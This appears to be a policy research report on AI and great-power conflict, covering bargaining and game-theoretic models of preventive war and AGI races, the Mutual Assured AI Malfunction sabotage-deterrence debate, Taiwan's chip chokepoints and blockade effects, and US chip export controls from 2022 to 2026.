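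*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) discusses three explanations for war that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995. One side may hide or exaggerate its strength, so that the other offers too little. The prize may be impossible to divide. Or one side may be unable to commit itself to a deal, because no authority above governments can enforce it. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, because two countries could draw lots for such a prize instead of fighting if each could trust the other to accept the result.

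Letting each side inspect the other's data centres would reduce the danger if it came from hidden strength. Inspections would not solve a commitment problem, and they might make it worse by showing a government how far behind it was about to fall. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and went to war once it was more certain.

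### The condition for a preventive attack

Now suppose one country expects to become weaker. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ today and p₂ from the next period on. War causes a loss of d per period. The country gives the future a weight of δ, between 0 and 1. All payoffs are averages per period.

If the country attacks now, it can expect p₁ − d. If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole prize, which adds 1 − δ to the average. From the next period the stronger rival will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is p₂ − d. An attack therefore pays when

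p₁ − d > (1 − δ) + δ(p₂ − d)

With δ = 0.9, d = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.5, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.055 + 0.9p₂. Peace fails if p₂ is below about 0.44, so an expected drop of just over six percentage points from p₁ is enough to cause war. The rising country would like to promise better treatment later in return for peace now. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both countries know this promise will be worthless once the rising one is dominant.

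Patience makes an attack more likely. With δ = 0.5, the declining country would accept today's concessions and never attack, however weak it expected to become. With δ = 0.95, it would attack if p₂ were below 0.47.

### Slower decline, costlier war and guaranteed sharing

Suppose the declining country's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 30%. If this happens in one step, it attacks. If it happens in four steps of five points each, its rival can prevent a war at each step, but only by giving up 90% of the prize in the first period, then 85%, 80% and 75%. After that, 25% is enough. Few governments could persuade their public to accept such a deal. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that lets power shift over any number of periods, finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war.

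Making war more costly has a limited effect. If d rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the threshold for p₂ falls only from 0.44 to 0.42. The higher cost makes attacking now less attractive, but it also weakens the declining country's threat to fight later, so its rival will offer it less. Only when d reaches 0.4 does the country never gain by attacking, because it then does at least as well by taking everything today and nothing afterwards.

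The condition above assumes that the rising country makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the declining country makes them instead, as in Powell's 2006 version, it keeps the savings, and the threshold is about 0.39 if war destroys 5% of the prize and 0.17 if it destroys 20%. The destructiveness of war is therefore a much better deterrent when the weaker side expects to share in the benefits of peace.

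An irrevocable guarantee from the rising country to share all future benefits would help most. A guaranteed share of 39% would be enough to prevent an attack, even if the rival would later have no chance in a war. That assumes the rival also receives the whole prize today. If the two split today's prize evenly, the guaranteed share would have to be 44%. Powell notes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that anything that increases what the rising side can commit to giving makes the problem easier.

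Sharing compute is an obvious option, but it is hard to guarantee. A government can't easily take back chips already in another country's data centres. But if the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a country that received 39% of it and nothing more would have about 16% a year later. The promise would therefore have to cover future deliveries, which the stronger side could stop. Chips are also a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in Powell's example of the 1967 war. Giving them up weakens the giver's position in the next negotiation, so the giver may fear further demands.

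### What the model implies about compute

In this model, a large but stable gap in compute is no reason for war, because the weaker side gets a smaller share but loses nothing more by waiting. The risk of war arises when a government expects the gap to let its rival build AGI first and expects AGI to bring military superiority. China is usually the declining country in this argument because it has less compute. The United States would be in the same position if it expected Chinese chip production to overtake its own supply.

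The model treats war as a gamble for the whole prize. A blockade of Taiwan or a cyberattack on a data centre has the narrower aim of preventing the shift in power. Because such an action may require much smaller sacrifices than a general war, a government might consider it much sooner.

Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Staying strong enough to deter a rival costs money every year. In the example, peace gives each evenly matched country 0.5 and war gives it 0.45. If deterrence cost more than 0.05 in every period indefinitely, a country would do better to fight once and end the expense. An endless race to buy chips could lead to war in this way.

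A first-strike advantage can also lead to war. If war would destroy 5% of the prize and both governments are very patient, peace fails when a country's chance of winning is more than about five percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. Cyberattacks that work only against an unprepared opponent might create such an advantage.

Powell himself doubts that shifts in power are often large enough to cause wars in this way. A government that is falling behind can usually reduce the shift by spending more on its forces. In an AI race it could buy more chips, unless its rival controlled the supply. Powell adds that such models are too general to be given realistic numbers. They also fail to explain some wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models predict peaceful behaviour from rising states, yet Germany and Japan started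 wars while they were weak and rising.

Experts also disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that a fast and open race could be safer, because governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty about each other's AI. In the bargaining model, however, a faster shift in power is harder to compensate for. A fast, open race could therefore reduce the danger from hidden information but increase the danger from broken promises.

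### RAND's models of the American–Chinese race

Two RAND reports apply game theory to AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single game between the United States and China. Their economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

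Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce. Each makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the threat of later punishment often helps players cooperate. One possible reason is that a country that expects to win outright has little punishment to fear. Cooperation becomes possible in the final version, where the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI accumulate, and both countries may want to limit that spread.

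*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows more exactly when cooperation becomes possible. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerated. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

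Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore changes the expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The table uses invented numbers, with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1. The American payoff comes first.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

The gain from accelerating is 1.6, which is more than the cost of 1, so both countries accelerate and get 5 instead of 6. If the cost c were 3, a country that accelerated while its rival held back would get only 4.6, so neither would want to abandon mutual restraint, which gives each 6. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate too, because it would get 3 instead of 1.4. With these payoffs, each country needs to be at least 53% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Verification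 can provide that confidence, but it would not help in the first case, where a country would accelerate even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. In the simplest version, each country chooses one pace and keeps it. Suppose the cost is 1 again, so the net gain from accelerating is 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation holds if countries earn at least 0.07 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, they must earn at least 0.6 more. An agreement may therefore be stable while AGI seems distant but collapse as AGI gets closer.

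Neither country can attack the other in this model, so it explains reckless development better than it explains an attack on chip factories. It also gives the two countries equal prospects and the same beliefs about the risks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal payoffs, or an advantage from coming second, could change the result. A large gap in compute makes the assumption of equal prospects particularly doubtful.

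*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether the threat of disaster restrains countries. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. If a first strike had an 80% chance of success and took no resources to prepare, the prize would have to be worth at least a quarter of the damage from failure to justify striking. In the AGI race, a country that waits gets almost nothing, and its restraint doesn't make a catastrophe less likely because its rival goes ahead anyway, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on its choice. Abraham and colleagues find that a larger risk can support cooperation because, in their model, joint restraint prevents the disaster. Which result applies depends on whether each government believes the other would stop.

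### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. It predicts that governments would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it could succeed. If every government expects this, none should make the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

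The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. In the bargaining model, it would prevent the shift in power with smaller losses than war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that leading AI projects are vulnerable because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A blockade of Taiwan would do this, though with far wider economic effects than a cyberattack on one company.

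According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage them. Both are plausible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, racing still offers a 10% chance of the prize, while stopping offers none. The threat would work only if sabotage did further damage, worth at least a ninth of the prize, or if stopping brought some reward. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend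 resources on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, which is a more modest aim than deterring one.

Other critics doubt that governments would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that it does not yet meet them.

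Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But a government would still have to discover that recursion had begun and act in time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

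RAND researcher Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) dangerous. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. MAIM also depends on a willingness to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so. Mazarr would prefer formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and systems that can survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over winning the race or restricting progress.

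Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation and verification would reduce it. Mazarr would disperse, hide and fortify data centres, while MAIM's supporters would avoid protection that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Fortification makes sabotage less likely to succeed, but may leave a frightened government with no option short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

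### How large and lasting a lead would have to be

All these arguments for conflict depend on AI giving the first country to develop it a large advantage that others can't soon match. In the RAND example, countries accelerate regardless only if being first is worth more than five times the shared harm from a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that losing the race is much less frightening if AI does not provide a decisive strategic advantage.

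Hendrycks and Khoja think that even if the United States and China are only months apart, recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could make the leader's advantage overwhelming before the other side caught up. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even then, he argues, a discovery would take years of testing and manufacturing to become a weapon or a product.

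Fearon, whose work began this line of theory, doubts that AGI would end the protection that nuclear weapons provide. In a chapter of the collection that includes Kreps's argument, he argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or stop every missile. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Even a country with far more compute could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If so, China's survival would not depend on its chip supply, though its influence over Taiwan or its share of world trade still might.

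A temporary lead could also be dangerous if it were large enough to win a war. Suppose AI will raise the leader's chance of victory from 50% to 80% for one period, after which the two sides will be equal again. During that period, the leader is the side that expects to decline. With the earlier numbers, it gets 0.75 by attacking and at most about 0.6 by waiting, so it attacks. Its rival can foresee this and so has a reason to attack first.

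*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that rivals may keep pace without fighting if they can steal an American project's research, but then the United States would also gain less from racing. The paper supports its prediction of pre-emptive strikes partly with a wargame in which the runners-up regularly fight, so games and theory are not entirely independent evidence for each other.

Governments act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could motivate a preventive attack even if a disarming strike were technically impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, though it describes the effects of AGI on international relations as very hard to predict. Unlike the players of Intelligence Rising,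 real governments have no rule that determines who wins, and would have to judge from uncertain evidence whether avoiding second place justified a war.

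## How concentrated chip production is, and what a disruption would do

How much a blockade of Taiwan would slow a rival's AI depends on how much computing power the rival would lose, and for how long. In late 2026 Taiwan still makes or packages nearly all the chips that American AI companies use, and TSMC's new fabs in Arizona could replace only a small part of them. If 90% of new supply disappeared, after a year the world would have less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had. But economic estimates suggest that China would lose more than the United States from such a disruption, and China would probably struggle to run TSMC's fabs if it captured them.

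### Five chokepoints in late 2026

| Stage | Main suppliers | Location | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | The Netherlands | Probably a decade or more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan has 62% of world capacity) | Mostly Taiwan | Two to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with most of the market | Mostly South Korea | Several years |
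| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for most leading AI chips | Mostly Taiwan | Perhaps two or three years |
| Server assembly | Taiwanese companies such as Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec | Taiwan and elsewhere | Perhaps a year |

The 62% figure comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026). The two to five years is Martin and colleagues' optimistic estimate for Taiwan's chip-making capacity as a whole. The other times are rough judgements based on how long such plants take to build and how long ASML took to develop its machines.

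Lithography would limit how fast anyone could rebuild chip production after a war over Taiwan. The war would leave ASML's factories untouched, but every new leading-edge fab needs ASML's machines.

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their memory in South Korea, so a blockade of Taiwan would not stop them directly. But they ship much of it to TSMC for packaging, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would disrupt South Korean ports too. China's difficulties show how important memory is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's production of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and estimates that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

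TSMC's main advanced packaging technology for AI chips is CoWoS. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Some alternatives are also Taiwanese. AMD's Helios AI system relies on the packaging companies ASE and Siliconware, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

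Server assembly is probably the easiest stage to move, since it needs no lithography and Taiwanese companies already do some of it abroad. But the supplier network is large. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, depends on 150 partners in Taiwan. AI servers helped push American imports from Taiwan above those from China in late 2025 for the first time in decades, according to Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China*.

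### Why "92 percent" is out of date

The common claim that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips comes from an older estimate of its share of manufacturing capacity for chips of ten nanometres or smaller. (Names such as "3-nanometre" label generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and don't measure every feature of a chip.) Sources also use this and similar figures to mean different things. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* uses 92% for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips that American companies design. Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, writes that Taiwan makes 90% of high-end chips.

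Bloomberg Economics' 62% is a better figure for Taiwan's share of cutting-edge capacity in 2024, when Taiwan also had 31% of the capacity for less advanced logic chips. Intel and Samsung can now make very advanced chips too. Both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*.

Measured by revenue, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 75%, up from 68% in early 2025, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Counterpoint's second-quarter figure for TSMC was 73%, close to TrendForce's 72.5%, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover old and new chips and include TSMC's factories abroad, but they exclude chips that companies such as Intel make for their own products. Zeng,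 who defines the industry more broadly, expected TSMC to have 44% in 2026.

For AI chips the concentration is higher than 62%, because most of the leading designers have built their products around TSMC's processes. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. According to the consultancy Chmura, Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, as of January 2026. That figure may include some wafers made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan. Huawei produces too little to change the total much, so it is reasonable to assume that a complete cut-off would stop 90% of new AI compute.

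### What the Arizona plants have changed

TSMC says it chose Phoenix for its first advanced American site in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. The plan now includes 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Only one makes chips so far. The dates below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

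| Arizona plant | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre | In operation | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometre | Building complete in 2025, equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometre and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not announced | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No date |
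| Fifth fab | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction in 2026 | No date |

The first fab's yield, the proportion of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix, and the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple's products in 2026. But it is a generation behind. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which have begun shipping, use a 3-nanometre process that Arizona won't offer until 2027. The site is also small compared with TSMC's operations in Taiwan. TSMC describes the site's output as tens of thousands of wafers a month, while Zeng reports a company-wide target of 165,000 a month for 3-nanometre wafers alone.

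A finished building is a poor measure of progress. The second fab will reach volume production about two years after its structure is complete, because TSMC has to install the equipment and get it to produce working chips consistently. Each customer must then test its own designs on the new line. TSMC is doing this in peacetime, with its own experienced engineers and the help of every supplier. A government trying to replace Taiwan's output during a war might spend more and waive permits, but it could lack both the engineers and the suppliers' help.

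Donald Trump expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of workers and water. New fabs help other industries sooner. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen at risk in 2026, but only about a million in 2030, as chip production expands in the United States and Europe.

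American fabs depend on China as well. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from there, and China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (*New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, 2026). In a war, fabs in Arizona could therefore lose some supplies when the United States most needed their chips.

### The arithmetic of a cut-off

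Suppose the world has an installed stock of 100 units of compute, which would normally grow to 230 in a year. New supply is then 130. If a blockade stops 90% of it, only 13 arrives and the stock ends the year at 113. In general, if the stock normally grows by a factor of *g* and the cut-off stops a share *L* of new supply, the stock after a year is

100 × [1 + (*g* − 1)(1 − *L*)]

The stock has recently grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at 2.6-fold over a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

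| Normal growth in a year | Normal new supply | Stock after losing 90% of it | Shortfall against normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 130 | 113 | 51% |
| 2.6-fold | 160 | 116 | 55% |
| 3-fold | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The growth rate has little effect on the final stock, because few chips arrive in any case, but it has more effect on how far the stock falls below normal. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a second year of the same cut-off would leave the stock at about 158 instead of 676, a shortfall of 77%. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, losing 90% of new supply would leave the stock only 30% below normal after one year. Taiwan's power over AI therefore depends on continued rapid growth in computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown far more slowly since. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not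 statistically significant.

The shortfall also depends heavily on the share of supply lost. If the cut-off stopped 62% of new compute, in line with Taiwan's share of cutting-edge capacity, the stock would reach 161 and the shortfall would be 38%.

If an attack destroyed half the installed stock but left the chip factories intact, each month's production would be twice as large relative to the remaining stock. With growth from 100 to 230 over the year, an average month adds about 11, which is 11% of the original stock but 22% of the stock left after an attack. At the current growth rate, an average month adds about 13, so the figure would rise from 13% to 27%. If the stock grows at that rate by the same percentage each month, the first month adds about 8 and the last about 20, so an attack at the start of the year would raise the first month's figure from 8% to 17%.

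The calculations leave out several things that would reduce the impact of a cut-off. Companies would still have chips in warehouses and unfinished data centres, and better software would get more computing from chips already installed. The government could also order Arizona's fab to make AI processors instead of phone chips, although the processors would still need packaging and memory.

Other omissions make the calculations too optimistic. Chips fail, and a company without spares would have to take working machines apart to repair others. A severe recession could leave AI companies unable to pay for the few new chips available. Some recent improvement came from better hardware, and that part would slow as deliveries slowed.

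### Who would lose more

Bloomberg Economics modelled the first year of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and estimated that China would lose 11% of its GDP, the United States 6.6% and the world 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion. South Korea would lose 23% and Japan 14.7%. For Taiwan, it assumed a loss of 40%, based on other modern conflicts.

A 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association also estimated that a blockade would hurt China more, costing it 16% of economic output compared with 11% for the United States, according to a summary by the financial website Finviz. In October 2026, Epoch AI traced how chips pass from one industry to another and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

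Bloomberg Economics' model suggests that chips are only part of the reason for China's larger total loss. It assumes that China would keep its older types of chip for its own factories instead of exporting them. China has 32% of world capacity for such chips. Chinese manufacturers would then be short of 30% of their chips, while production elsewhere would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips. China's larger loss therefore probably comes mainly from the end of its trade with the United States and its allies. Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips, so the two results support each other less than they first appear to.

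All of these numbers depend on how well companies could improvise. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a factory's output falls as much as its chip supply, because one missing component can stop a production line. Stockpiles would reduce the damage, but a complete halt in industries that use chips would raise the world's loss above 15%. The American estimate leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and may understate a collapse in AI share prices. A blockade without a war would do less harm, cutting output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60% and output of cars and home electronics by 30%.

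A major disruption would hurt the United States most in AI and phones. Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips the country imports, according to the think tank ITIF (2025), well below its share of graphics processors. ITIF estimates that a major disruption would raise the price of logic chips for American manufacturers by 59%. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales. Personal computers would be less affected, since Intel supplies more than 70% of their processors.

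A comparison of compute alone gives the opposite result to the GDP estimates. The United States would lose more because it receives more, but it would start far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares can be treated as starting stocks of 72 and 10 units. If American supply fell by 90% while China's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a scenario very favourable to China, the United States would have about 84 units after one year and China 26. China would need roughly three years to draw level.

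A blockade of Taiwan would also reduce China's supply of computing power, so China would take longer to overtake the United States. China gets much of its compute from chips made in Taiwan, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out, and a war would probably end both legal sales and most smuggling. Huawei has become China's largest source of new computing power, at least by its chips' official specifications, according to Epoch AI. But if Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year and Huawei's falls from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, Huawei's output grows by only about half in two years. A blockade would therefore slow the growth of the American lead much more than it would help China overtake.

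### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe that the island's chip industry protects it, an idea known as the silicon shield. In one version, China would damage its own economy by attacking a supplier it needs. According to a Stimson Center account written during Joe Biden's presidency, China relied on TSMC to make up 70% of its shortfall in chips. In the other version, the United States would have a strong reason to defend the source of its companies' chips. The Taiwanese team in the CNAS game counted on both.

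Critics reply that valuable factories invite an attack, because China might want to capture them or deny them to the United States. Martin and colleagues argue that dependence can also weaken a defender, because the side best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips has the advantage.

The evidence that China wants to capture the factories is weak. Like the Global Taiwan Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing's claim to Taiwan does not depend on any economic benefit. It adds that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. A government that expected to own TSMC soon would have little reason to do this, but it might do so to prepare for a war that destroyed TSMC. By making China less reliant on TSMC, the proposal would reduce both the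 benefit of capturing the factories and the harm from losing them.

In explaining Beijing's caution, Bloomberg Economics mentions chips only as part of the economic cost. It considers an all-out attack on Taiwan unlikely for now, mainly because China might fail if the United States intervened, and failure would be catastrophic for the Communist Party. It thinks an attack would be most likely if Beijing believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. On this view, chips make a war more expensive but are not the main reason to start or avoid one.

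The shield is also weaker for AI chips than for chips in general, because China's AI companies already have limited access to TSMC, while American ones depend on Taiwan almost completely. Mickle reports that federal officials have warned executives at companies such as Apple, AMD and Qualcomm in secret briefings that a blockade could cut off their chips. Yet years of subsidies and tariffs have done little to change where the industry buys. If fear of a rival's AI ever became Beijing's main concern, a cut-off would do the most damage in the years before factories in Arizona can make and package large numbers of the newest chips.

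### Whether captured fabs would work

No army has ever captured a leading-edge fab, so the evidence on what would happen to Taiwan's fabs in a war is indirect. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centres, and Bloomberg Economics expects that even precise strikes could damage the fabs. Cyberattacks could cut their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers it likely that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip manufacturing.

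If the fabs survived, China would need foreign suppliers to keep them running. The fabs use lithography machines from ASML and other imported equipment that needs regular maintenance, spare parts and chemicals. In a war, as McCallion argues, the United States and its allies would cut off these supplies. China could use the parts already in Taiwan for a time and might learn to copy some of them. Its own chipmakers have had years to replace foreign equipment but still produce far less AI compute than TSMC.

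The staff would be just as hard to replace. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few people have. Samsung can buy ASML's best machines and has made chips for decades, but Counterpoint Research still names the yield of its 2-nanometre process as the main obstacle to winning orders. If China captured TSMC's equipment without its engineers, it would have a harder task than Samsung, because it would also lack Samsung's suppliers. Some Taiwanese engineers might cooperate, though, for money, out of fear or to protect their families.

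Even if China captured a TSMC fab in working order, it could not immediately make AI chips there. Nvidia and other American companies would stop sending designs, and Huawei would have to adapt its own to TSMC's process, which could take a year or more. The chips would also need high-bandwidth memory from South Korean and American companies, whose governments would surely forbid the sale. A shortage of this memory already seriously limits Huawei's production, and capturing more capacity for processors would not relieve it.

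China has a better chance of gaining from TSMC through a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Beijing could blockade Taiwan, or seize a few outlying islands, to bargain for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC and ASML. The fabs would then keep their engineers and their supplies of spare parts and memory chips. An American government that did not expect AI to become decisive might even see selling to China as good business.

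## The record of chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips. These export controls are the main real-world example of one state contesting another's computing power. The US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than its companies wanted to buy, but those companies still get much of their computing power from smuggled and remotely used chips. One researcher estimates that such chips make up almost half of China's AI compute.

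### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange in two models, the A800 and the H800, and kept selling to China. CSIS counts about 790,000 of these chips sold before BIS restricted them too in October 2023.

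The 2023 revision classified chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. BIS also put 13 Chinese chip developers on a list that requires foreign factories to get a licence before supplying them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which paired a slow processor with fast memory and was better suited to running models than to training them.

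| Date | Change | Tighter or looser? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that catch the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
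| April to July 2025 | A halt to H20 sales, then permission to resume | Both |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of the H200 | Looser |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and approved companies there | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote use, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

BIS issued the diffusion rule, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled the parameters of some AI models as well as chips. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement left doubts about older requirements, and a year later BIS had to confirm that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences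 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026).

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such exports. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

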